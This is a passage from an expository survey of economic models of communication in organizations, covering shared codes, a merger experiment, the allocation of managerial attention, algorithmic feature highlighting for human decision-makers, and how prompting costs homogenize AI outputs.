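Crémer and colleagues prove that this order holds in general. A common code is best when the cost of imprecision, c, is low, a translator when it is moderate, and separation when it is high. The firm with a common code serves many clients with imprecise words, so its profit falls fastest as c rises. A translator lets the firm serve the same number of clients with more precise words, but the firm has to pay the translator whatever the value of c. Separate units serve the fewest clients with the most precise words, so their profit falls least as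 diagnosis becomes more expensive.

The second and third columns of profits differ very little, and in this example a translator who costs more than about 0.024 is never the best choice. The model also assumes that the translator's diagnosis is free, which makes the job easier than it would be in practice. Crémer and colleagues report the same order when the translator's diagnosis is merely cheaper than everyone else's. They think of the translator as a manager, which gives a hierarchy a purpose other than passing hard problems up to people who can solve them.

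A common code also becomes more attractive when cooperation brings in more clients or when the units' clients are more alike. If a fifth of each unit's clients came from the other unit's population, the best separate codes would also cost 2.0. The common code would then lose no precision, and the firm should adopt it if cooperation brings any gain.

Vocabulary size also matters, but its effect is less regular. With one word, separate and common codes both cost 4. Separate codes cost 0.2 less when there are two words and 0.1 less when there are three, and the costs are equal again at four. Separate codes therefore help most when people can learn some, but not all, of the words they need.

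### Cheaper information technology

Information technology can make a vague message easier to interpret. For example, a specialist who reads that a patient has a lung disease discussed in a recent issue of a medical journal can find the article with a quick search. The model treats this as a fall in c, so separate units should begin to cooperate, and firms that use managers as translators should replace them with common codes. Information would become more centralized because everybody would record it in the same categories, but decisions would become less centralized because people in different units could deal with each other directly.

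An explanation based on conflicts of interest suggests the opposite. If headquarters lets local managers decide only because they know more, it should be able to take those decisions back once it has a central database.

Crémer and colleagues cite several studies that fit their prediction better. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that firms that used more information technology gave workers broader responsibilities and decentralized more decisions. Rajan and Wulf found that the number of managers who reported directly to chief executives grew over time. Crémer and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show whether common codes caused the changes. They also say that the effect of information technology on the range of activities within a firm needs more research.

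The two detailed cases offer more direct evidence of the mechanism. In 1994 Microsoft's business units kept their accounts in different categories, and the company had eighteen personnel databases that classified people differently. Robert Herbold, then its chief operating officer, introduced common categories. By his account, managers could then understand any unit's figures and decide quickly themselves. Some managers objected, and the head of the German business said that its own system captured important local details. Herbold ran the change, so his account of its benefits is not independent, but the German objection is consistent with the loss of precision that the model predicts.

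The other case is the B-2 bomber, which four companies began designing in 1981 with a shared engineering database. The database used agreed rules for describing parts and defined fourteen families of them. According to Nicholas Argyres, whose study Crémer and colleagues use, these rules reduced the need for a single authority to coordinate the companies. This is good evidence that a common code can replace some of the coordination a manager would otherwise provide, although we can't tell from one project how often it does.

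### One word with two meanings

In the model, the people using a code understand it. In practice, two groups may use the same word for different things without realizing it. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over the no-fly zone in northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. Crémer and colleagues draw their account of the incident from a book by Scott Snook, who attributes the failure partly to differences between the two services' codes.

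The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army did not. The Air Force pilots therefore didn't expect any American helicopters in the zone, and the Army pilots didn't think they were breaking the rule for aircraft there. The crew of the radar plane monitoring the area thought they were responsible for airplanes but not helicopters. The Army also used "AOR", short for "area of responsibility", to mean the area outside northern Iraq, while the Air Force used it to mean northern Iraq itself.

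The third difference was in how the two services interpreted the rules for an electronic system that identifies aircraft as friendly or hostile. As a result, the helicopters were using the wrong frequency, and the fighters' equipment did not recognize them as friendly. The investigators found no individual guilty. Several things went wrong at once, and we can't tell from this case how much each misunderstanding contributed. But neither service wanted American helicopters to be shot down, so the case is a clear example of people who share a goal but act on different meanings.

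Units A and B could easily get into the same difficulty. Suppose each calls its most common problem "standard" and all the others "special". When unit A's salesman says "standard", he means problem 1, but unit B's engineer looks for problem 4. When he says "special", he means problems 2, 3 and 4, but she considers 1, 2 and 3. If he sends her one of his typical clients, there is a 70 percent chance that she won't consider the client's actual problem. An unfamiliar word would do less harm, because she would know to ask what it meant or consider all four problems.

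*Separated by a Common Language* (Koçak and Puranam, 2022) studies differences of this kind with computational models of people who start with different codes and try to develop a shared one. The main difficulty in the simulations is unlearning an old code, which is harder than learning a new one. Communication suffers most from code clashes, in which two codes connect the same words and situations in different ways. Clashes are likely to be hardest to recover from when people draw on the same stock of words but have developed their codes in different environments. This is how "standard" came to have two meanings in units A and B, and it resembles the position of the Army and the Air Force. Because the results come from simulations, they show what follows from assumptions about learning, and experiments or field data would be needed to find out how strong the effect is among real people.

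### Merging two codes in the laboratory

*Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (Weber and Camerer, 2003) reports an experiment that measured how much time people lose when their codes differ. Each "firm" was a pair of students who had the same sixteen photographs of office scenes. In every round, the experimenter showed one student, the manager, eight of the photographs in a particular order. The manager described them in any way she liked, and the other student, the employee, had to pick them out in the same order. Both earned more if they finished sooner, so they shared the same goal.

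The pairs played twenty rounds and took turns as manager. The first round took them 249 seconds on average, the tenth 95 and the twentieth 48. Much of the improvement came from shorter names. One pair began by describing a picture at length as three people looking at charts on two computers, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Another pair named a picture after a professor whose class they were both taking, and the name meant nothing to the student who joined them later.

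Weber and Camerer then merged two firms in each of eleven sessions. A manager and an employee from one firm worked with an employee from the other for ten more rounds. The average time rose from 48 seconds to 130 in the first round after the merger. It was 111 seconds over the first five rounds and 61 over the last five, compared with 52 in the last five rounds before the merger. The merged firms still did much better than beginners, so their experience with the old codes helped somewhat.

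The merger also slowed employees who already knew their manager's code. In the first merged round, they took 114 seconds and new employees took 146, and by the fourth round both took about 80. In five control sessions, groups of three who worked together from the start were as fast as the pairs, so having a third person in the group does not by itself explain the slowdown.

A real merger might have saved the cost of one manager, since three people now did the work of four. Weber and Camerer calculated that this saving would make up for a merged firm's slower work if the firm averaged about 69 seconds. On average, the merged firms were that fast only from the sixth round on, so a firm that expected to stay together for a long time might still have gained from merging.

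The students underestimated the problem even though they had seen both firms' earlier times and could earn money for an accurate forecast. They predicted an average of 69 seconds over the ten merged rounds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 forecasts were too optimistic. The students also tended to blame each other. Employees from the acquired firm rated their old managers' competence at 6.7 out of 9 on average and their new managers' at 4.8. Employees of the acquiring firm rated the newcomers below their old colleagues, even though they recognized that the newcomers' task was harder. People may therefore mistake a difference in vocabulary for a lack of ability, just as a principal may mistake missing information for a different goal.

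The experiment does not test the partition model directly. The students were not limited to K words and could identify any picture given enough time; their code let them do it faster. The merger also lasted only ten rounds. Crémer and colleagues cite a later study by Munyan and Camerer in which merged groups eventually performed as well as groups that had not merged. The evidence in this setting is therefore strong for a temporary loss but weak for a permanent one.

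In a more recent experiment with larger teams, Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026), in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, put 465 people recruited online into 93 teams of five. Each member saw a set of abstract figures, and the team had to work out which figure appeared in everyone's set. Between the first trial and the fifteenth, the median time fell from almost 9 minutes to 1.2, and the median number of messages fell from about 100 to 35. The typical team completed only ten trials, so the fifteenth-trial medians describe the minority that stayed to the end.

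The messages also turned into lists of labels. The share of nouns, verbs and adjectives rose from about half of all words to about three-quarters, and Reagans and colleagues use this share to measure how much a team relied on jargon. When team members' messages still differed from each other, teams that used more jargon gave more correct answers. Jargon made no difference in teams whose messages were already similar, because almost everyone was answering correctly. Reagans and colleagues did not assign jargon to teams at random or register their hypotheses in advance, so it is hard to be sure that jargon caused the better answers.

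The teams' labels also suggest that some codes would be easier to merge than others. Most teams called one figure a bunny or a rabbit, but different teams called another a zombie, a hiker or a flag. Two teams that had never met would probably understand each other's name for the first figure but would need to agree on a name for the second.

### Can an organization pick its best code?

Crémer and colleagues assume that the organization finds the best code and that all its members adopt it. They offer two reasons. First, organizations do make deliberate choices about their vocabulary, as Microsoft did. An earlier version of their paper, *Codes in Organizations* (2003), adds the example of SEMATECH, a consortium of American semiconductor manufacturers. The consortium compiled a dictionary of technical terms because many of the companies had been proud of their own names for things. Second,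 Ariel Rubinstein has studied evolutionary models in which efficient languages emerge without anyone designing them.

*Organizational Languages* (Birger Wernerfelt, 2004) models a team whose members, rather than a designer, choose the code. The members hold different pieces of information and try to coordinate their responses. They can't communicate everything instantly, so they send longer or shorter sequences of messages in a coarse code. Warglien explains in *Language and economic organization* that the team is allocating resources and that each member has a private estimate of the resources' value. Wernerfelt asks which codes would be equilibria, meaning that no member could improve the outcome by changing code alone. Because members gain from using the same code as everyone else, there can be several equilibria, some more efficient than others.

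An inferior code can survive in unit A because neither member gains by changing it alone, as with the code that divided a rectangle the wrong way. Suppose the members learned their two words when problem 4 was the most common, so one word means problem 4 and the other means any other problem. This code now costs 2.8 per client, while the best code costs 1.8.

A team of two could agree to switch vocabularies, but switching gets harder as more people have to change at the same time. Warglien draws on Arrow's idea that learning a code is an investment people can't recover, so a firm's vocabulary may continue to reflect the circumstances in which it developed.

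Wernerfelt also finds that different groups may keep different codes in equilibrium, but only if coordination matters more among some members than among others. This could be the case for two departments whose staff mostly talk to colleagues in their own department. Crémer and colleagues would see these as two separate units that have chosen the codes that suit them. On Wernerfelt's account, the two codes may also be an accident of history, so we cannot tell from their existence whether the firm would be better off with one.

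*Codes in Organizations* shows that if each unit cares mainly about its own results, a common code will favour the needs of whoever adopts it first, and units will share codes too rarely because each ignores the benefit to the others. The B-2 database may be an example of the first effect, as its final code was very similar to the one Northrop already used. In a team with a single payoff, neither effect should occur, and the only remaining problem is moving everyone to a better code.

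Some experimental evidence suggests that people solve this problem by letting one person decide. Warglien describes an experiment he ran with Reinhard Selten in which pairs had to agree on strings of arbitrary signs for geometric figures. Often one member designed the code and the other followed, although nobody had assigned these roles. This supports the assumption that the code is designed, at least in groups of two.

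The same experiment shows a limitation of models that count words. Pairs developed a separate name for each figure when the same figures kept coming back, but when the figures kept changing, they developed something like a grammar, with signs for particular features that they could combine to describe a new figure. Hong and Zhao (2025), in *The emergence of language differences in artificial codes*, also find that the codes people develop in a laboratory depend on what varies in their environment. If words can be combined, K words can distinguish many more than K things. For instance, eight words, four for a pump's size and four for its material, can identify sixteen kinds of pump. Crémer and colleagues' limit applies most naturally to codes in which each message is a single label, such as an accounting category or a type of fault.

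Even a firm that knows the best code may be right to keep an old one for a while. Changing unit A's code would save 1 unit of diagnosis per client. If confusion during the change used up the equivalent of 500 units, the firm would need 500 clients to recover them, and the mix of problems would have to stay roughly the same until then. Crémer and colleagues conjecture that codes last longest where problems hardly change, because a specialized code remains suitable, and where problems are highly unpredictable, because a general code is the best the firm can do. Between these extremes, the firm has to keep deciding whether its clients' problems have changed enough to justify teaching everyone a new code.

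## How an organization divides limited attention

A shared vocabulary makes each message clearer, but colleagues still need time to send messages and take them in. An organization can save some of that time by settling in advance what everyone will do. In a 1958 passage that Dessein and colleagues quote, James March and Herbert Simon called this "coordination by plan", in which people follow schedules they already know. They contrasted it with "coordination by feedback", in which people pass on new information as it arrives. March and Simon expected organizations to rely more on plans when the situation is stable and predictable.

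A plan can fail when people improve on it without telling each other. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) gives an example from a management book about camera design at Kodak. Several groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time, starting from the same basic design. Each group made changes, often good ones, without telling the others. The parts usually did not fit together, and the groups had to start over.

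### Following the plan or adapting

Suppose a camera has four parts and each part has its own engineer. Engineer i learns sᵢ, the ideal setting for her part this month. She chooses a setting aᵢ, and each colleague j has to make a matching adjustment, cⱼᵢ. The plan is the average value of sᵢ, which everybody knows. Dessein and colleagues, building on the model of Dessein and Santos, write the loss from task i as

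φ(aᵢ − sᵢ)² + β Σⱼ (cⱼᵢ − aᵢ)²

The weight φ measures how important it is for a part to suit its own circumstances, and β measures how important it is for the other parts to match it. All n engineers want to minimize the total loss.

Say the engineer moves a fraction α of the way from the plan to the ideal setting. This fraction is her adaptiveness. She falls short by the rest of the distance, which costs φ(1 − α)²σ² on average, where σ² is the variance of sᵢ. A colleague who learns her setting matches it exactly. A colleague who doesn't learn it assumes that she followed the plan, which costs βα²σ². If each of her n − 1 colleagues learns her setting with probability r, the expected loss is

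σ²[φ(1 − α)² + β(n − 1)(1 − r)α²]

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best adaptiveness:

α = φ / (φ + β(n − 1)(1 − r))

The expected loss is then φσ²(1 − α). With four engineers and φ = β = 1, an engineer should move a quarter of the way to her ideal setting if she can't reach anyone, and the whole way if she always reaches everyone.

Dessein and Santos also let the organization choose how many tasks each worker does. A worker needs no messages to coordinate her own tasks, so if each worker does T tasks, n − T replaces n − 1 in the formula. However, workers with broader jobs give up some of the benefits of specialization. The table shows the results for one of Dessein and Santos's examples, which has twelve tasks, φ = 3 and β = 1.

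| Chance that a message gets through | Best number of tasks per worker | Adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.43 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.85 |

When no messages get through, workers stay close to the plan, so broadening their jobs would prevent too few mismatches to justify the lost specialization. When 50 percent get through, the organization gives workers more freedom and broadens their jobs to limit the resulting mismatches. When 95 percent get through, workers coordinate almost entirely through messages, so they can specialize again.

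Earlier research had led economists to expect that better communication would increase specialization. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont (1994) studied how organizations divide the work of processing information when specialists can do it faster. Suppose someone who reads both cost reports and sales reports needs six minutes for each, while someone who reads only one kind needs four. One person would take 240 minutes to read forty reports, and two specialists would take 160 minutes between them. Dividing the reading saves labour if the specialists can combine their findings in less than 80 minutes of their combined time, so faster communication favours specialization. Dessein and Santos accept this effect, but point out that an organization with better communication will also adapt more, so it will have more to coordinate.

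They also find that organizations that are only partly adaptive tend to do badly. Broad jobs make it safer to give workers freedom, which in turn makes broad jobs more useful, so the best organization is often either very rigid or very adaptive. If circumstances become slightly less predictable, it may be best to reorganize completely.

In *Attention in Organizations* (Dessein and Prat, 2015), headquarters has to pay to work out a good procedure for each task, and the procedure goes out of date as conditions change. Procedures and communication are substitutes, because a procedure helps a colleague only when a message has failed. Cheaper communication may therefore lead a firm to give up its procedures, but never to introduce them.

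### Why identical tasks get unequal attention

So far, every engineer's message has had the same chance of getting through. Under the meeting-time budget of Dessein and colleagues, r becomes 1 − e^(−λtᵢ) for a task that gets tᵢ of the total time τ. The engineer's best adaptiveness is then

α(tᵢ) = φ / (φ + β(n − 1)e^(−λtᵢ))

The first minutes spent on a task do the most to get its message through, which is a reason to give four identical tasks equal time. But the value of a message also depends on how far the engineer has moved from the plan. If she followed the plan, her colleagues learn nothing new from her message. A small increase in r reduces the expected loss by β(n − 1)α²σ² times that increase, so doubling an engineer's adaptiveness, α, makes her messages four times as valuable.

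Attention and initiative reinforce each other. An engineer who gets more time can adapt more, because her colleagues will probably find out, and the more she adapts, the more her colleagues gain from listening to her. As a result, the curve α(t) is S-shaped. Each extra minute adds more to adaptiveness than the one before until α reaches one-half, and less after that. An organization with little time does best to move a few tasks up the steep part of the curve and leave the others at the bottom.

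Dessein and colleagues call an organization focused when some of its tasks get no attention. The tasks that do get attention are its focal tasks. If the tasks are identical, the focal tasks should share the time equally. Whenever two of them have unequal amounts, moving a little time from one to the other, in the right direction, raises the payoff. With k focal tasks, communication therefore saves

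Γ(k) = φσ²·k·[α(τ/k) − α(0)]

For the four engineers, with φ = β = σ² = 1, the loss without communication is 3. The table shows how much each arrangement reduces this loss.

| Number of focal tasks | λτ = 1 | λτ = 4 | λτ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.225** | 0.698 | 0.749 |
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.922 | 1.396 |
| 3 | 0.203 | **0.925** | 1.733 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.901 | **1.845** |

When λτ is 1, a single focal engineer reaches each colleague with probability 0.63 and moves 48 percent of the way to her ideal setting, while the other three move 25 percent. If all four share the time, each reaches a given colleague with probability 0.22 and moves 30 percent of the way. Sharing gets more messages through, since four chances of 0.22 add up to 0.88, compared with 0.63 for the single engineer, but it saves less because those messages are about engineers who have hardly departed from the plan.

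The number of focal tasks rises in steps as time becomes less scarce. In this example, one focal task is best until λτ reaches about 2.2, two until about 3.9 and three until about 5.6, after which everyone gets equal time. Near a step, the choice between the two neighboring numbers barely matters. At λτ = 4, for example, two focal tasks save almost as much as three.

Focusing on one task doesn't gain much at λτ = 1 either. It reduces the loss of 3 by 0.225, compared with 0.199 for equal sharing. The difference is much larger when the tasks depend heavily on each other. If mismatches add ten times as much to the loss (β = 10) and λτ is 4, focusing on one task reduces the loss by 0.61, while equal sharing reduces it by only 0.20. In this model, setting priorities therefore helps much more when parts must fit closely than when they can tolerate some mismatch.

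Growth has a similar effect, because each engineer's departures from the plan affect more colleagues. If the company in the example has λτ = 4 and grows from four engineers to eight without adding meeting time, the best number of focal tasks falls from three to two. Adding a ninth engineer reduces it to one. Dessein and colleagues compare this with young firms that stop deciding everything together as they grow.

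### How a task can lose all its attention

If the tasks are identical, the organization has to choose some of them, but the model doesn't determine which. If one task matters slightly more than the others, it comes first, and its rank may matter more than its exact importance.

Suppose λτ is 1, the lens has importance φ = 1.05, and the other three parts have importance 1. The lens engineer then gets all the meeting time and moves 49 percent of the way to her ideal setting. If the importance of the lens falls to 0.95, another part gets all the time instead. The lens engineer then moves only 24 percent of the way, and her colleagues no longer respond to her circumstances.

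If the meeting schedule had stayed the same, the lens engineer would have moved 46 percent of the way, so almost all of the drop comes from the lost attention. Everyone in the model still wants the same thing, and her work is nearly as important as before, though she could easily see this as a loss of trust or favour.

### When equal attention is better

Whether an organization should focus its attention depends on how quickly extra attention loses its value. In the main model, each additional unit of time reduces the chance of missing a message by the same proportion. If one unit leaves half of the original uncertainty, two leave a quarter and three leave an eighth. Sims's entropy cost gives the same pattern for noisy messages.

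Dessein and Prat consider meetings in which each unit of time gives colleagues one more independent, noisy reading of an engineer's circumstances. If each reading is as noisy as the circumstances are variable, one reading leaves half the uncertainty, two leave a third and three leave a quarter. The value of each additional reading of the same engineer now falls so fast that equal attention is always best, however scarce time is. With four readings, giving one to each of the four engineers saves 0.60, while giving all four to one engineer saves 0.375.

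An organization therefore needs to know what kind of news its people pass on. Colleagues either hear about a change to a part's dimensions or they don't, which is close to the main model. A sales manager's sense of where demand is heading may come from many partial reports, which a model with repeated readings describes better.

Even when the value of attention falls this rapidly, some people may deserve more of it than others because more depends on them. Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2015), in *Communication and influence*, study a network in which one person may need to match another's action closely while the other barely needs to match hers. Each person chooses how much effort to spend on speaking to each colleague and on listening to them. Unequal influence comes from differences in these needs, whereas in the model of Dessein and colleagues it can arise even when everyone's needs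 are identical.

If Alice and Carol both need to match Bob, they may communicate even if they don't need to match each other, because each one's news will affect what Bob does. When coordination matters much more than adaptation, a person's total influence is roughly proportional to her eigenvector centrality, which is high if other people with high centrality depend on her.

Calvó-Armengol and colleagues also find that a group with strong ties among its members talks less to outsiders, and outsiders try harder to listen to the group. As those ties strengthen, the group's influence on everyone else first rises and then falls. The head of such a group can have more influence than people above her in the hierarchy.

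Each person in their network maximizes her own payoff, so the network is not a team in the sense of team theory. This self-interest leads people to communicate too little, and especially to speak too little, because speaking benefits the speaker only if someone else uses the information. A planner for the whole group would choose as much speaking as listening if they cost the same. According to Dessein and Prat, an earlier version of the model also included a solution for a team with a common payoff, and the results were qualitatively similar.

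### Evidence from firms

Managers spend most of their working time communicating. Dessein and Prat cite a study by Oriana Bandiera and colleagues in which meetings, phone calls, events and similar activities took up more than 80 percent of executives' time. In another study they cite, senior executives spent more than two days a week in meetings with at least three coworkers, and meetings took up 15 percent of an organization's collective time. These figures show how much time communication takes, but not whether organizations concentrate their attention on a few tasks.

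Changes over time are more informative. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2014), whom Dessein and colleagues cite, found that top executive teams in Fortune 500 firms had almost doubled in size over recent decades, mainly because more managers of particular functions had joined them. The model predicts that if better communication technology raised λ, more people will have their information heard, which seems to have happened here. But firms may have enlarged these teams for other reasons, and colleagues may not listen to the managers who joined.

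Dessein and colleagues also point to the clothing industry, which moved toward what they call lean retailing as electronic data exchange made communication easier and retailers increasingly needed to keep up with fashion. Easier communication and the growing need to keep up with fashion should each make an organization rely less on plans, so the case fits the model but doesn't show how much each contributed to the shift.

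The evidence on job scope is thinner. A 1986 comparison of Japanese and American workers, which Dessein and Santos cite, found that workers whose tasks depended more on each other had more specialized jobs. Dessein and Santos predict this when an organization responds to tight links between tasks by scripting everyone's actions, as on an assembly line. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, so it offers limited support.

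Dessein, Lo and colleagues, in *The Management of Knowledge Work*, track managers' attention more closely, using detailed data on teams of architects. They expected a manager to specify and delegate tasks at the start, then coordinate the team as unexpected events came up. Managers were indeed heavily involved early in a project and less involved as it progressed. Those who had better information beforehand spent less time on the early stages, as we would expect if much of that time goes into planning.

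When a manager had a heavier workload, she was less involved in a project and her team spent fewer hours on it. One person's lack of attention can therefore hold up the work of several others. Projects also took more team hours and earned less when the manager was either more or less involved than the researchers' model predicted. This suggests that each project has a right amount of attention, but it doesn't prove that the wrong amount caused the extra hours, because a project in trouble may need more time from everybody.

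### An algorithm that chooses what a person sees

In Dessein and colleagues' model, the organization divides its attention before anyone knows what has happened. If someone could read every report first, they could choose which items deserve attention in each case. An algorithm might do this for a person who doesn't have time to read a whole file, such as a doctor with a long medical record or a manager with a pile of job applications.

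*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that sees all the features of a case and highlights at most k of them for a person. The person sees the highlighted features and their values, forms a view of the rest, and makes the decision. The algorithm's designer and the person have the same goal. The algorithm can only point to real features, so the person can check what it shows her. This may be harder with a summary written by a language model.

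How well highlighting works depends on how the reader interprets the algorithm's choice of features. A naive reader accepts the highlighted values as given and fills in the rest from her prior. A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose those features.

For example, suppose a building has two pumps, and it is equally likely that both work, that only the first has broken, or that only the second has. The algorithm may report on one pump, and the loss is the total squared error in the reader's probabilities that each pump has broken. If one has broken, the algorithm should report it, and the reader then knows the state of both. If both work, telling a naive reader that the first pump works raises her probability that the second has broken from 1/3 to 1/2. Her loss is then 1/4, compared with 2/9 if the algorithm reports nothing, so it should stay silent even though it could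 report a true and relevant fact. A sophisticated reader who knows the rule can infer from the silence that both pumps work, so her loss is zero.

A designer who counts on sophisticated readers can convey much more with one highlight. Suppose a house may have a garage and may need $9,000 of repairs, with all four combinations equally likely. If exactly one of these is true, the algorithm reports whether the house has a garage. Otherwise, it reports whether the house needs repairs. A sophisticated reader can work out both facts from either report. For instance, if she reads that the house has a garage, she knows that it needs no repairs.

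The rule is useful only to a reader who has learned it. A naive reader does badly because half the time she hears only about the garage and has to guess the repair cost. With repairs measured in thousands of dollars and a garage counted as 1, her average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always reported the repairs.

The best highlights for a sophisticated reader are also hard to compute. Guo and Spiess prove that the problem is NP-hard even if every feature has only two values and the algorithm may highlight just one feature. If the reader is naive and the limit on highlights is small and fixed, a computer can try every permitted set of features and keep the one that leaves her closest to the truth.

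If a naive reader wants to know all the features, and the features are independent and each either present or absent, the best algorithm highlights the biggest surprises in each case. It would usually leave out a feature that occurs in 2 percent of cases, but would put it near the top whenever it occurred. A designer who had to use the same list for every case would choose the most uncertain features, those with probabilities near one-half.

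Suppose an inspector has a long checklist of possible faults, each present with probability 0.2, and an algorithm can highlight a tenth of the items. The average squared error per item is 0.16 without highlights and 0.144 if the algorithm always reports on the same tenth. If the algorithm instead works down the list and highlights each fault that is present until it reaches its limit, the error falls to 0.096 for a naive reader and 0.080 for a sophisticated one. The sophisticated reader does better because she realizes that the items the algorithm skipped before reaching its limit have no faults.

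Guo and Spiess tried their approach on survey data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis-St. Paul area. A simulated naive reader had to estimate a home's market value and its other characteristics. The algorithm could highlight any of 43 characteristics, but not the market value. In the table, a loss of 1 is the reader's loss without any highlights.

| Number of characteristics shown | Same ones for every home | Chosen for each home |
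|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Showing ten well-chosen characteristics led to a lower loss than showing all 43. When the algorithm could stop once another characteristic would increase the loss, it showed 25 for the typical home, and the loss fell to 0.132. Guo and Spiess explain that many minor characteristics add noise to the reader's estimate of the home's value.

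However, the algorithm in this exercise had access to the home's recorded value, which the reader could not see and a real algorithm may not have. Under the model's assumptions, no reader could get the loss below 0.236 from the characteristics alone. The loss fell below that level because the algorithm used the recorded value to pick the characteristics that would lead a naive reader toward it. An algorithm without access to the value would have to estimate it first, and its highlights would be only as good as that estimate.

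The exercise also involved no people. Guo and Spiess cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Aligned goals and a sensible choice of highlights may therefore not be enough if people don't use the information as the model assumes.

People often know things that the algorithm doesn't, such as what they noticed when they visited a house. For a sophisticated reader, this extra knowledge can only reduce the expected loss. A designer who doesn't know what the reader knows can therefore minimize the worst-case expected loss by planning for a reader with no extra knowledge. This guarantee doesn't hold for naive readers, who ignore what the choice of highlights implies.

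Sophisticated readers draw conclusions from what the algorithm leaves out, which can mislead them if their statistical model is wrong. When Guo and Spiess tested readers with three highlights on a new set of artificial homes generated from their model, sophisticated readers had a lower loss than naive ones (0.229 versus 0.271). On real homes, sophisticated readers had a slightly higher loss (0.264 versus 0.249) because the model didn't quite match the actual housing market. Guo and Spiess recommend choosing highlights that work for a reader who takes them at face value.

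## What people leave out of prompts

A person writing a prompt decides what the AI will see, just as an algorithm that highlights features decides what a person will see. Each further sentence takes time to write, so she will usually stop before she has said everything.

### When writing more is worth it

In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) work out how much such a person should write. Suppose people ask an AI for a wedding speech, and each person has a taste θ for how sentimental it should be. Tastes follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which the AI has learned in training. Its prior is therefore correct, but doesn't specify the taste of the person asking.

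Her prompt conveys her taste with some error. The AI receives s, which equals θ plus random noise with variance v, and she can reduce v by writing more. The AI then produces the speech with the smallest expected squared error:

output = (1 − w)·s + w·μ, where w = v / (v + σ²)

The weight w is how strongly the AI relies on the average taste. If she adds nothing to the bare request, w is 1 and she gets the default speech, μ. If d is the distance between her taste and the average, her total expected loss is

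L = w(1 − w)σ² + w²d² + λ·½ ln(1/w)

The first two terms are the fidelity error, the expected squared gap between the speech and her taste. One comes from the noise in her prompt, and the other from the AI's pull toward the average. The last term is the cost of the information she sends, at λ per nat, as in models of rational inattention. She can also write the speech herself at a fixed cost, Γ, and get exactly what she wants.

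The table shows what different people do when σ² = 1, λ = 1 and Γ = 1.1.

| Distance from average taste | What she does | Fidelity error | Cost of effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Accepts the default | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | Accepts the default | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | Writes instructions | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | Writes more | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 2.5 | Works alone | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

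About 61 percent of people accept the default, 33 percent write instructions and 6 percent work alone. Castro and colleagues prove that people always sort themselves in this order, although one group may be empty. When λ is at least σ², people start writing at a distance of √(σ²/2 + λ/4), which is about 0.87 here.

The person at 1.5 wants a more unusual speech than the person at 0.8, but gets one closer to her taste. For people who accept the default, the fidelity error is d², so it grows with distance until writing becomes worthwhile. Beyond that point, people write enough to bring the error down again. The largest error, about 0.75, therefore falls on someone just inside the threshold. The default clearly misses her taste, but not by enough to make explaining it worthwhile. She isn't the worst off overall, because she avoids the effort of writing.

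A price of 2 per nat ended all communication when the team had to fix the precision of its messages in advance. In this model, each person knows her own taste before deciding how much to write, so at the same price everyone more than one standard deviation from the average, about a third of the population, still writes.

The decision to write a detailed prompt also suggests that the writer's taste is unusual, but the AI in the model treats the detail only as a reason to trust the message. If everyone in the example used the AI, the tastes of those who write would vary 2.2 times as much as the population's. A prior that is correct for the population therefore pulls the AI's output for these people too far toward the average. Castro and colleagues find that a somewhat wider prior lowers the average loss when everyone uses the AI. Their proof covers values of λ of at least 2σ², and their numerical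 examples suggest the same for smaller values. A narrower prior, which might result from filtering unusual views out of the training data, mostly hurts people with unusual tastes and does little for anyone else.

### Why the results become alike

The speech the AI writes for each person is on average closer to μ than that person's own taste is, so the speeches vary less than the tastes do. Castro and colleagues call this homogenization. In the example, the tastes have a variance of 1. The variance of the speeches is about 0.53 if everyone has to use the AI, and about 0.62 if the most unusual 6 percent can work alone.

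When everyone uses the AI, the variance always falls as λ rises, but when people can work alone, it may fall at first and then partly recover, because more of the unusual users choose to work alone when λ is higher. In both cases, the full variety returns as λ approaches zero.

The AI in this model makes no mistakes, and each user does what is best for her. Homogenization alone therefore doesn't show that an AI has the wrong goal or that its users are careless. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who used generative AI wrote stories that were more alike. That fits the model, but the writers might also have picked up the AI's ideas and come to prefer them. The model excludes this possibility because it keeps tastes fixed.

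If the AI's default differs from the average taste, that difference carries over into the speech of everyone who accepts the default. People who write instructions can correct some of it, so the average speech never differs from the average taste by more than the default does. A small shift in the default may still be hard to detect from users' satisfaction, because it brings speeches closer to the tastes of almost as many people as it moves them away from.

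### Training on the results

The speeches may end up in the training data of the next AI. Castro and colleagues model this as a loop in which the distribution of results in one round becomes the AI's prior in the next. The AI then underestimates how much people differ, which makes its prior harder to shift.

Suppose the prior narrows from a variance of 1 to 0.25. The weight on a prompt with a noise variance of 1 then falls from 1/2 to 1/5. To get back to 1/2, the user has to cut the noise variance to 0.25, which raises the information she sends from 0.5 bits to about 1.16. Some people will decide this is no longer worth the effort and accept the default, which narrows the next prior further.

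Whether everyone ends up with the same speech depends mainly on the most unusual people. The first three rows of the table assume that everyone uses the AI, λ stays constant, and tastes are symmetric around the average.

| Conditions | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| No taste lies beyond some fixed distance from the average | All results are identical after a finite number of rounds |
| Tastes have no limit but finite variance | Results never become identical in a finite number of rounds, but their variance may approach zero |
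| Extreme tastes are common enough for the variance to be infinite | The variance of results stays infinite |
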